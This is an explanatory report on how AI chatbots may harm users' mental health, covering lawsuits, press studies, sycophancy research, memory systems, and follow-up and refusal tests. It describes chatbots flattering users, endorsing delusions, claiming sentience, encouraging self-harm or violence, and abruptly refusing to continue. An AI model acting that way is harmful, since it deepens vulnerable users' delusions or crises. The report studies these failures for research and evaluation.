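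The 38 patients are 0.07% of the 54,000 whose records the group searched. The risk to chatbot users is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used one. The 38 would be 0.14% of users if half the patients used chatbots, and 3.5% if one in fifty did. Surveys suggest that roughly 25% to 50% of people in some general or user samples have used language models for mental health, but *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German psychotherapy clinic, notes that there are few estimates for patients. The true figure would be higher if some cases went undetected, and lower if some of the 38 deteriorated for other reasons.

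Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, and he says the new findings support his hypothesis that chatbots can significantly harm people with mental illness. The clinicians' records are consistent with that hypothesis, but they don't compare similar patients who did and did not use chatbots, so they don't show that the users fared worse.

Press coverage gives a broader but less reliable picture. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) searched Google News for chatbot names combined with words such as "suicide", "psychosis" and "crisis", and screened the first 100 results of each search. From 214 articles, it kept 71 in English or French, which described 36 separate cases. An article had to describe a psychiatric deterioration or crisis, so the sample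 could not include people whom a chatbot had helped.

Of the 61 articles with complete information on severity, 35 described a case that ended in suicide. These are counts of articles, so a death that ten outlets covered would count ten times. The outcome was fatal in 19 of 21 such articles about minors and 17 of 35 about adults. Journalists may be less likely to write about a teenager's stay on a psychiatric ward than about a death, so this difference does not establish that chatbots are deadlier for teenagers. Of the 29 articles that gave a length of use, 23 described months, which fits the pattern of a care relationship but may also reflect which stories journalists choose to report.

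Of the 71 press articles, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied mainly on police or medical documents. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. The press reports and the lawsuits are therefore largely the same evidence, and treating them as separate sources would count it twice. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly acknowledged another possible explanation for what happened.

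### Did the chatbot cause it?

These cases often have other possible explanations. Carrier had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder, which is associated with a high risk of suicide. According to his parents, Raine disclosed suicidal thoughts in November 2024, about two months before the worst of the alleged replies began. If so, the replies did not start his suicidal thinking, although they could have deepened it or kept him from getting help.

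Prior illness makes it more likely that someone would have died anyway, but it may also make a bad reply more dangerous. A healthy reader might laugh at a message confirming that federal agents are watching the house, while someone in the early stages of psychosis might act on it. OpenAI's point about Raine's history therefore weakens the claim that ChatGPT caused his suicidal thoughts more than it weakens the claim that ChatGPT contributed to his death.

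Not every case involves a known mental illness. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, say that he had no history of mental health problems and had used ChatGPT only occasionally until three months before his death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegation that the chatbot steered him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. The family also says that a police investigation found no mental illness or family conflict. The case is a counterexample to the idea that only people with a psychiatric history are at risk, but it is weaker evidence that he had been well, because teenagers can hide depression from their families and police cannot diagnose it after death.

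People already in crisis may also use chatbots more. They may be awake at night and unable to reach a therapist, or not want to worry their friends. This alone could make heavy users look as if the software were harming them. Take a million adults, 10,000 of them in crisis, and suppose that chatbots have no effect on anyone. People in crisis die by suicide at a rate of 1 in 500 a year and everyone else at 1 in 20,000. If 40% of those in crisis become heavy users but only 5% of the rest do, the result is:

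| | People | Of whom in crisis | Expected suicides a year | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 53,500 | 4,000 | 10.5 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 946,500 | 6,000 | 59.0 | 6 |

Heavy users die at about three times the rate of everyone else, entirely because of who becomes a heavy user. This selection bias could also hide a benefit. If a chatbot prevented a quarter of suicides among its heavy users, it would still appear to more than double their risk.

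A fair comparison would match heavy users with people who were equally ill beforehand and used chatbots little or not at all. Researchers could also compare each person with themselves, for example by checking whether they used chatbots more in the week before a hospital admission than in earlier weeks. That would remove differences between people, but the illness could still be causing the heavier use, since someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and type more. Records of what the chatbot wrote would help, because the amount of use does not show whether the chatbot gave good advice or encouraged the mania.

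Read in full, a chat log shows the order of events, how often good and bad replies occurred, which kind came last, and whether the user tried to get round a safeguard. Lawyers for a family will quote the worst replies, and the company will count the referrals to crisis lines. Both can be accurate and still mislead. Even a full log doesn't show what happened away from the screen, such as an argument with a partner or a missed appointment.

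Of the four deaths, Wan's has the clearest physical path from advice to harm. The medical examiner attributed it to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the level of the drug in her blood was about a fifth of the usual therapeutic minimum, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. This kind of death also happens to people who take their medication. It kills roughly 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy a year, so about 70 in a million would die this way in any 25-day period, whether or not they used a chatbot. But poorly controlled seizures are a major risk factor, and Wan reported a seizure three days before she died, so stopping the drug probably played a part.

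It is less certain that she stopped because of ChatGPT. Cutting the dose was her idea, and she might have gone ahead alone. She might also have asked her neurologist, who told the New York Times that he would not have considered it. She expressed concern 158 times, which suggests that she was still open to being talked out of the plan. That makes the chatbot's alleged reassurance more important than if she had only asked for a schedule.

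### People who say a chatbot saved them

Some users report the opposite effect. In a study published in 2024, Maples and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The 30 reports from this one survey of one product nearly equal the 36 cases in the whole media review.

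The comparison doesn't show that chatbots save more people than they harm. The survey covered only surviving users who chose to take part, and they had to judge what would have happened without Replika. Someone who credits it might otherwise have called a friend, or the impulse might have passed. But the families in the lawsuits make the same kind of judgment when they say a chatbot caused the harm, so it would be inconsistent to accept one set of accounts as proof of cause and dismiss the other as anecdote.

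The publicly known cases don't show whether chatbots prevent more harm than they cause. A death can lead to an inquest, a lawsuit and months of coverage, while someone who put off a suicide attempt after talking to a chatbot may never tell anyone. Many harms also stay hidden, because families may not know that a chatbot was involved or may be unable to open the account.

The viewpoint article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes many of the benefits of chatbots as real, but reports that many clinicians see a minority of users move towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A chatbot that comforts a lonely student through a bad night may use the same warm, agreeable manner to tell another user that his neighbours really are spying on him.

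### From cases to numbers

One authentic transcript is enough to prove that a system can fail in a particular way. The replies that Tessa's tester published proved this even though no one was injured, and Wan's logs may prove it whatever a court decides about her death. Developers can use such cases to write tests in which a user rejects crisis lines, reports new symptoms while cutting a dose, or asks for help with a secret mission. They can also check whether an alarm reaches a person.

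However, transcripts of these failures cannot show how often they happen unless someone also counts the conversations that went well. Psychiatric Times (2025) published a review of reported chatbot harms whose authors knew of no systematic monitoring or research on the subject. The Danish study has since examined a defined group of patients, but it does not report how many of them used chatbots.

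The number of deaths that chatbots add or prevent is even harder to find. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal intent, or 0.15% of its users, which implies about 800 million users. At the world suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A 1% change in risk would add or prevent about 720 deaths a year, and the 36 cases in the media review and the 33 coordinated lawsuits are compatible with either an increase or a decrease of that size.

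National death statistics would probably not reveal a 1% increase in suicides, since the rate often changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons. Even if researchers did measure a 1% increase among users, about 99 of every 100 suicides in that group would still have happened without the AI. To judge whether a particular death would have happened without it, they would need the full chat log, the medical history and an account of what else was happening in that person's life.

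## How long conversations drift toward harm

According to the complaints in the Carrier and Wan cases, ChatGPT's early replies were much better than its later ones. This kind of gradual worsening over turns or sessions is called drift, and a test that grades one answer to one question cannot detect it.

The usual explanation is a feedback loop between the user and the assistant. Martin half suspects that his colleagues are reading his email, and mentions it to an assistant he has used for months. The assistant replies that the pattern sounds worrying and that he is right to trust his instincts. Martin becomes a little more certain and begins his next message with "now that we know they're doing it". The assistant generates its next reply from a conversation that contains his claim and its own agreement, which makes further agreement more likely. Later the software saves a note that Martin's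 colleagues monitor his email, and inserts it into future sessions. His wife thinks he is imagining things, so he stops raising the subject with her and soon discusses it only with the assistant.

A user's mood can drift in the same way. A depressed user writes that she is a burden to her family, and the chatbot replies with sympathy for how hard it must be to be a burden. She feels worse, and in her next message she treats it as settled that she is one.

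The loop depends on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) traces this tendency to training. Developers train models to give replies that people rate highly, and people often give high ratings to replies that agree with them.

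### How agreement turns into certainty

Suppose Martin starts out 10% sure that his colleagues are reading his email, which is odds of 1 to 9. How far an agreement should move him depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the chance that the assistant would agree if his suspicion were true, divided by the chance that it would agree if the suspicion were false. If Martin thinks the assistant agrees with 80% of true suspicions and 40% of false ones, the ratio is 2, and each agreement doubles his odds. After five agreements:

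odds = (1/9) × 2^5 = 32/9, so probability = 32/41 = 78%

But if the assistant would have agreed whatever the truth was, the ratio is 1, and his belief should have stayed at 10%. Most real systems probably fall somewhere between these extremes:

| How the assistant behaves | True likelihood ratio | What Martin should believe after five agreements | Chance of five agreements if he is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
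| Judges every claim on its merits | 2 | 78% | 1% |
| Agrees automatically half the time | 1.29 | 28% | 17% |
| Always agrees | 1 | 10% | 100% |

Martin reasons soundly in every row. He goes wrong only if he expects the assistant in the first row but is using one of the others. With the assistant in the second row, his chance of ending up 78% sure of something false would be one in six instead of one in a hundred.

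Even 78% is too high if the five agreements are not independent. They all come from one model, whose earlier replies affect its later ones. If the first agreement made the other four automatic, those four add no information, and Martin should stop at 18%.

Chandra and colleagues built a formal model of this loop. Their simulated user starts out 50% sure that a statement is true and updates her belief perfectly by the rules of probability. In each of 100 rounds she voices an opinion, and she is more likely to voice the one she currently finds more probable. The chatbot then reports one of two pieces of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make it up. The sycophantic chatbot is programmed only to please her in that round. Each piece of evidence shifts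 her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of the false answer once she has received 12 more pieces for it than against it. The researchers counted how many simulated users reached that point.

Very few users became convinced of a falsehood when the chatbot was impartial. The share rose with the proportion of sycophantic replies, and the increase was already statistically significant when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, half the users became convinced, because the conversation amplified whichever opinion they happened to voice first. A chatbot that made up evidence at random also misled some users, but fewer, because its errors did not follow the user's opinions.

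Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped, but the chatbot could still mislead users by choosing which truths to report. Warning users about sycophancy also helped, especially against extreme flattery, which is easy to notice. A moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled some of the warned users. A chatbot restricted to true statements was better at misleading them than one that made things up, probably because selective facts leave fewer signs of flattery.

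The simulation shows that a user can spiral this way without being ill or irrational. But the simulated user hears about the question only from the chatbot, so the simulation can't establish how often this happens to real people. If Martin trusted his wife as much as the assistant, each of her disagreements could cancel one of the assistant's agreements. Losing that correction may therefore do as much damage as the agreements.

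### What long context and stored memory change

Most tests of sycophancy use short conversations with strangers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of ordinary chatbot queries from 38 US students, who averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, based on posts to a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student drawn from that history.

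| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

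In three of the five models, a short summary of the user increased agreement far more than everything the user had written. The summary came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Some of the effect was unrelated to the user, since padding the context with unrelated conversations made Llama 4 Scout's replies more sycophantic by 15 points and Gemini's by 9.

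A harder test of GPT-5.2 suggests that developers have not solved the problem, despite the encouraging result for its predecessor, GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated short conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, and later asked the model a question on which that misconception leads to the wrong answer. They measured how often the model gave the user's wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without any background. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it had the full earlier conversation and 41.2% of the time when it had notes from a commercial memory system called Mem0. Two other memory systems produced rates of 34.3% and 18.1%. On science and medical questions the rates were much lower, at 1.1% with the full conversation and at most 3.7% with a memory system.

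The main cause appears to be that the memory software saves only short snippets of the conversation, often keeping the user's claim and dropping the assistant's correction. In Martin's case, the software might save only the suspicion, even if the assistant had said that slow email usually has a technical cause. In a variation of the experiment where the assistant criticised the user's claim, the rate with Mem0 hardly changed, at 42.1%. When the user also admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%.

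So in that system a correction lasts only if the user accepts it. This is a serious weakness for people with delusions, who most need the correction to be saved but are the least likely to accept it, since psychiatrists define a delusion partly by its resistance to contrary evidence. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem substantially by including the assistant's side of the conversation and by storing a summary of the discussion instead of isolated facts. They all work for Writer, an AI company. The test conversations were synthetic and had no more than four turns, so the experiment is better evidence of a mechanism than of what happens after six months of use.

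The highest published failure rate needs the most caution. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on questions where stored beliefs could bias the answer. However, the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. The result shows that nearly all current models have this weakness, but not how often users encounter it. Deleting all memories would also be dangerous, because the chatbot would forget facts such as a user's past suicide attempt. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a system can tell when to use, update or ignore a memory.

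Long conversations can also weaken safeguards against directly dangerous replies. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations. In October 2025 the company published a 40-turn test on requests for instructions about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version was more stable. One likely reason for such a decline is that the developer's instructions make up a smaller share of the text the model processes as the user's messages and the model's replies accumulate.

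The October result suggests that training can reduce this kind of drift, at least over 40 turns. But at the message rate alleged in the Wan case, 40 turns would cover less than a quarter of one day's conversation.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real conversations of this kind. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, the Human Line Project, and one of the 19 died by suicide. A language model labelled every message using 28 categories. In a sample of 560 checks, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

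Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots described themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. It is unclear which caused which, since people enjoying a long conversation may also be more likely to turn romantic.

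Two of the researchers checked by hand all the messages labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. For the 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged it, 17% and 33%. Whichever is correct, these severe failures occurred at a far higher rate than any reported in the trials of purpose-built systems.

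None of these percentages applies to users in general. The participants had volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group. Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, but the rate might be about the same in the logs of people who came to no harm. In that case, most users would tolerate sycophancy without being harmed, and researchers would need to explain what made these 19 different.

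The logs also show how a delusion passes from one session to the next. Each participant had about 250 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but a few very long ones raised the average to about 82. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality, then pasted that text into many new conversations. He was doing by hand what a memory system does automatically, so switching off the memory would not have protected him.

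In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues used this collection to estimate who was influencing whom. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages that came before it, giving less weight to older ones. It estimates four influences separately:

| Influence of delusional messages | Turns until half the influence is gone | Typical effect on the odds of another delusional message |
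|---|---|---|
| User's messages on the chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User's messages on the user's later ones | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot's messages on its own later ones | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence overall, and they kept it endorsing a delusion long after the effect of the user's original message had faded. A version of the statistical model without the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs significantly worse.

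The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies, normally a virtue in an assistant, seems to keep the delusion going. This partly changes the usual account of sycophancy, because a chatbot that was only copying the user would recover as soon as the user wrote something sensible. Mehta and colleagues conclude that evaluators should also test whether a system can recover after it has produced a harmful reply. Starting a new conversation should help because it removes the old replies from the context, unless stored memory or the user puts them back.

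The numbers are less certain than they look in the table. They come from only 19 people, and the model treats the labels as correct, although about a third of the user messages labelled delusional were not, according to the majority of human raters. The labelling software also used the three preceding messages as context when labelling each one. A delusional message might therefore have made the next one more likely to be labelled delusional, which would exaggerate the short-term influences.

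### Harm without an unsafe reply

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and a growing preoccupation with the chatbot, even when a reviewer would find nothing in their conversations that breaks a rule. Suppose Martin's sessions grow from 20 minutes an evening to four hours, and he now goes to bed at three. A polite and accurate reply at two in the morning does him no harm by itself, but it gives him a reason to stay up. Lost sleep makes people more anxious and suspicious, and it can help bring on mania in someone with bipolar disorder. Martin is then more likely to need company the next night.

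The authors recommend judging whole conversations by their direction, not just by the final reply. They add that even a complete transcript would not be enough, because two people can write nearly the same words in very different states of mind, and some patients at the highest risk say the least. Researchers would also have to ask users how certain they feel after a session, whether they would still consider evidence against their belief, how strongly they want to continue, and how they slept that night.

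*The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) describes another way for a normal reply to do harm. A language model tends to produce the reply that suits most people who would send a given message. If someone writes that a drug cartel is after him, sensible advice for most people is to contact the police or find somewhere safe. But the same advice confirms the delusion of a man with untreated paranoid schizophrenia.

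A simple rule to contradict delusions would not solve this, because direct contradiction often fails even when a therapist tries it. Garcia and colleagues list four ways of responding to a delusion: acknowledging how much it matters to the patient, challenging it, steering the conversation elsewhere, or playing along. Psychiatrists generally regard only playing along as harmful, and they choose among the others partly from tone and behaviour, which a chatbot that receives only text cannot observe. With Martin, a chatbot could ask how he is sleeping and whether he has talked to his wife, without agreeing or disagreeing about the email.

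The argument that harm can build up through individually acceptable replies is plausible, but it could be used to blame the chatbot for almost any decline in a regular user. It needs evidence that heavy use itself makes people worse, and the trial evidence is limited. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice for different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, and to socialise less with other people. However, the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, while participants decided how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. The finding about heavy use is therefore a correlation, and lonely people may have chatted more.

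A better test would randomise the amount of use and run for longer than four weeks, since the process is supposed to take months. Researchers could give half of a group of heavy users a daily time limit, or a version that stops suggesting new topics after midnight, and compare the two halves' sleep and social contact after several months.

### Could the illness be driving both?

Mania can lead to heavier chatbot use and grander ideas. A sycophantic chatbot will agree with those ideas, and its replies will become grander too. Use, agreement and delusion will then all rise together in the log, as they would if there were a feedback loop, even if the chatbot has no effect on the illness. People have long built new technology, including radio and television, into their delusions without the technology necessarily being the cause.

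Mehta and colleagues' analysis partly answers this objection. They asked whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next message beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict, and found that they do. A chatbot that only mirrored the user would add nothing to the prediction if the record of the user's side were complete.

But the record is incomplete, because the labels record only whether a message endorses a delusion, not how strongly. If Martin writes a mildly suspicious message on Monday and a frantic one on Tuesday, both could receive the same label. If the chatbot is more likely to agree with the frantic one, its agreement will help predict a delusional message on Wednesday even if it didn't influence him, because it indicates how ill he was on Tuesday, which the label left out. The researchers acknowledge that unmeasured factors of this general kind could explain part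 of their result.

The objection applies most strongly to claims about how many people chatbots have made ill. It does much less to excuse the chatbots' replies, which could prolong an illness they did not cause. It also doesn't apply to the experiments on memory, in which researchers changed what the model received and measured what it wrote, with no patient involved. Those experiments show that long use can make a system more agreeable. It remains uncertain how much that extra agreement changes the beliefs of someone who is already unwell.

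To test whether chatbots contribute to users' decline, a developer with a less sycophantic version ready could release it first to a random half of its users and, with their consent, compare psychiatric admissions in the two halves. If illness alone drives the decline, the rates should be the same. This would be ethical because it gives some vulnerable people a better chatbot rather than deliberately feeding them delusions. No university could recruit enough people to measure outcomes this rare, but a company like OpenAI could.

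## Missing follow-up, abrupt refusal and loss of the service

A chatbot that never flatters its users can still fail them by not following up. When Ruth, the widow with heart failure, wrote that she could not see the point of going on, her assistant responded well. Suppose that the next evening she asks for help with a letter to the pension office, and the assistant writes a good letter without mentioning the night before. A reviewer who read only the second session would find nothing wrong, but a nurse who had talked to Ruth the night before would have asked how she was.

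### Support that comes too early, too late or not at all

Min and colleagues built a test for failures of this kind. They turned the chat histories of 22 donors into personas for a language model to play, varying tone and knowledge of health to make 1,584 of them. Each persona had 60 sessions with an assistant that kept notes from one session to the next. The researchers ran three versions of every simulation. In two of them, a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or acute anxiety interrupted the ordinary talk halfway through. The user never brought the crisis up again in one version and returned to it between one and three times in the other. The third version had no crisis, for comparison. With three types of crisis and three versions for each persona, there were 14,256 simulations.

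Working with three clinicians, the researchers defined good timing by comparing what the advice asked of the user with how far the user had recovered:

| User's state | Advice for getting through the moment | Advice to arrange further support | Advice on long-term treatment or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | Well timed | Premature | Premature |
| Calmer but still hurting | Well timed | Premature | Premature |
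| Open to next steps | Lagging | Well timed | Premature |
| Rebuilding a routine | Lagging | Well timed | Well timed |

Advice the user asked for did not count as premature, and neither did arranging support critical for safety during the crisis. It would have been premature for Ruth's assistant to urge her, on her worst night, to join a weekly bereavement group. If she asked about such groups a month later and it offered her a breathing exercise, that would be lagging.

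A session counted as an omission if it lacked support that the clinicians considered critical for safety at that stage, such as a way to reach professional help. It counted as unproductive if the assistant did something actively unhelpful, such as playing down the risks of self-harm. Only 1.8% of sessions were unproductive, and 68.9% contained at least one thing the clinicians recommended. Omissions were far more common:

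| Crisis | Omission rate if the user never mentions the crisis again | Omission rate if the user returns to it |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 59.3% | 30.8% |
| Self-harm | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Anxiety | 82.7% | 66.8% |

A test for harmful statements alone would have passed about 98% of these sessions. The most common omissions were failing to follow up and failing to help plan the next steps. For suicidal thoughts, the omission rate roughly halved when the user raised the subject again. Support therefore depended heavily on the user asking for it, which is a poor arrangement for someone who talks less as they get worse.

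The memory system may explain part of this. It gave the assistant summaries of the latest session and up to four earlier ones, so the summary of the crisis would have dropped out after about five sessions. Only the facts the assistant had saved would have remained.

The rates in the middle column are hard to interpret because the paper describes the graded sessions both as the crisis sessions themselves and as sessions after the crisis. If ordinary later sessions count, some of the omissions may come from conversations about, for example, a recipe three weeks afterwards, where not mentioning the crisis could be tactful. Min and colleagues leave open whether unprompted check-ins would prevent a relapse or be an unwelcome reminder.

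When the user never returned to the crisis, 20.8% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 14.9% when the user did return to it. Among users who were ready to move on, the share of lagging advice ranged from 19.0% after self-harm to 41.6% after anxiety, and it was not significantly lower when the user returned to the crisis. To check whether the assistant simply tended to rush, the researchers compared its advice in crisis conversations, excluding moments of acute crisis, with its advice in matched calm stretches of the same simulations. They found that 7.4% was premature in the crisis conversations and 2.3% in the calm stretches. The rate was highest, at 18.4%, for users whose recovery had stalled, who were probably the least able to act on a long-term plan.

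All these figures describe one assistant, Gemma 4-31B, which anyone can download and run. In a small side test of 30 sessions each, Gemma made 13 recommendations and GPT-5.4-mini made 56, and a model that gives advice four times as often could make quite different mistakes. Another language model did the grading. Two people who checked 90 advice messages agreed with its labels 70.7% of the time, and their agreement with each other scored only 0.57, where 1 is perfect. These labels are too uncertain to support conclusions about differences of a few percentage points. The paper gives no agreement score for the omission labels, so the exact omission rates are also uncertain, although the grader would have to be very biased to create the whole gap between 1.8% and 59%. The users were also simulated, and may not behave like real ones.

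### When the user turns down help

A system can also offer the right help once and then stop. Alice Carrier had reportedly told ChatGPT that she did not find crisis lines helpful. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after a reply like hers. In September 2026, the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

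All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at first, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in their first reply. They would therefore have scored about equally on a test that graded only that reply. They differed in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten. Eight of the 17 stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

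A chatbot can keep recommending help and still respond poorly. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash still recommended outside help in 99.3% of conversations but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. During the refusals, the four Claude models asked about safety in almost every reply but rarely mentioned outside help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2.0%) asked why the user was refusing or what stood in the way. The reason matters because someone who refuses a crisis line for fear of a police visit needs a different suggestion from someone who can't afford a therapist.

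Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five product lines where they could compare two versions, the newer version gave up sooner, and in the two OpenAI lines persistence fell by about half. This weakens the common reply to lawsuits that the model involved was an old one. But the simulated user refused in the same words every time, and the researchers used a developer interface, without the extra instructions and safety software that a consumer app may add. It is also unclear how many times a chatbot should repeat itself.

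### Why a refusal can feel like rejection

Some chatbots respond to danger by declining to continue and showing a scripted message with a crisis number. Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that this can itself cause harm. For example, a user confides in a chatbot over many sessions and gets warm, attentive replies, then writes something more desperate that triggers a safety rule and an impersonal, scripted reply. Having just disclosed the worst thing so far, the user may conclude that it was shameful to say, or that even a machine has had enough of them, and may tell nobody next time.

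The argument relies on an analogy with therapy, where ending treatment without a transition counts as abandonment and breaches professional ethics. The analogy is reasonable for the user's feelings, since people do form attachments to chatbots, but it does not show how often a refusal causes harm or how serious the harm is. Ni and Yang describe one anonymous social media post in detail and present their account as a framework for research, not as a finding.

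The best direct evidence comes from *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 32 people using language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Only 13 of the users had ever encountered a refusal. One said it felt like losing a friend. Another told the chatbot that a single drink now made him tired. It replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor, which he found infantilising. A woman with a disability said that suggestions to take a walk outside could make her distress worse. She preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject because she at least knew what had happened.

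The survey ratings were much milder than the quotations. Participants rated example refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, a difference that means little in groups this small. Both groups together rated the short-term effect at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07, about neutral. The examples came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so ordinary refusals might have scored better. The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, though he added that he lives ten minutes from a crisis centre.

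A refusal can also fail without hurting the user's feelings. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots in a mental health crisis, quotes a respondent who was frustrated that the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline. They went to sleep instead of calling. The night passed safely, but the message had not connected them to anyone. A refusal can also move the conversation to a system with different safeguards. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her.

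There is therefore good evidence that some people feel rejected, but little that the rejection leads to serious harm. Ni and Yang propose a staged alternative to abrupt refusal, in which the chatbot explains its limits before any crisis, acknowledges the user's distress, says plainly that the limit comes from its own design, offers at least two options and agrees on a next step. They want randomised trials of this approach, partly because a gentler exit might keep a user in a dangerous conversation for longer. Such a trial should count how many people contact someone within a day, since a kinder message could make users feel better without leading more of them to get help.

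A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study said that therapists who have to break a patient's trust in an emergency can hope to repair it later because of the human connection they have built. She doubted that an AI could do the same, but a chatbot with stored memory could at least try. Another clinician suggested having the chatbot ask whom the user had called. This kind of follow-up was often missing in Min and colleagues' simulations.

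### Losing the chatbot altogether

A company can change or close a service for everyone at once. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using people's data, citing risks to emotionally vulnerable users and to children. Within days Replika blocked erotic talk with its companions, and that spring it restored the feature for people who had joined before February. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users called their companions cold, hollow or "lobotomized", and cites research that found depression and traumatic reactions. When another companion app, Soulmate, closed later in 2023, users held digital funerals.

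OpenAI's GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but many people had come to rely on it as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, brought GPT-4o back for paying users after a backlash, and announced in early 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-4o that February. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) includes comments from a Japanese user who wrote about crying all morning and an English-speaking user who complained that the new model was worse at reasoning. The protest therefore included dissatisfied customers as well as people in grief.

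Users also notice changes that the company may not have made. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed a Reddit community and found that 22% of its discussions about models mentioned a companion's personality shifting while the model version stayed the same. Some of these shifts may come from stored memory or from the randomness in a model's replies. Users can feel the loss of a familiar voice just as strongly as if the company had changed the model.

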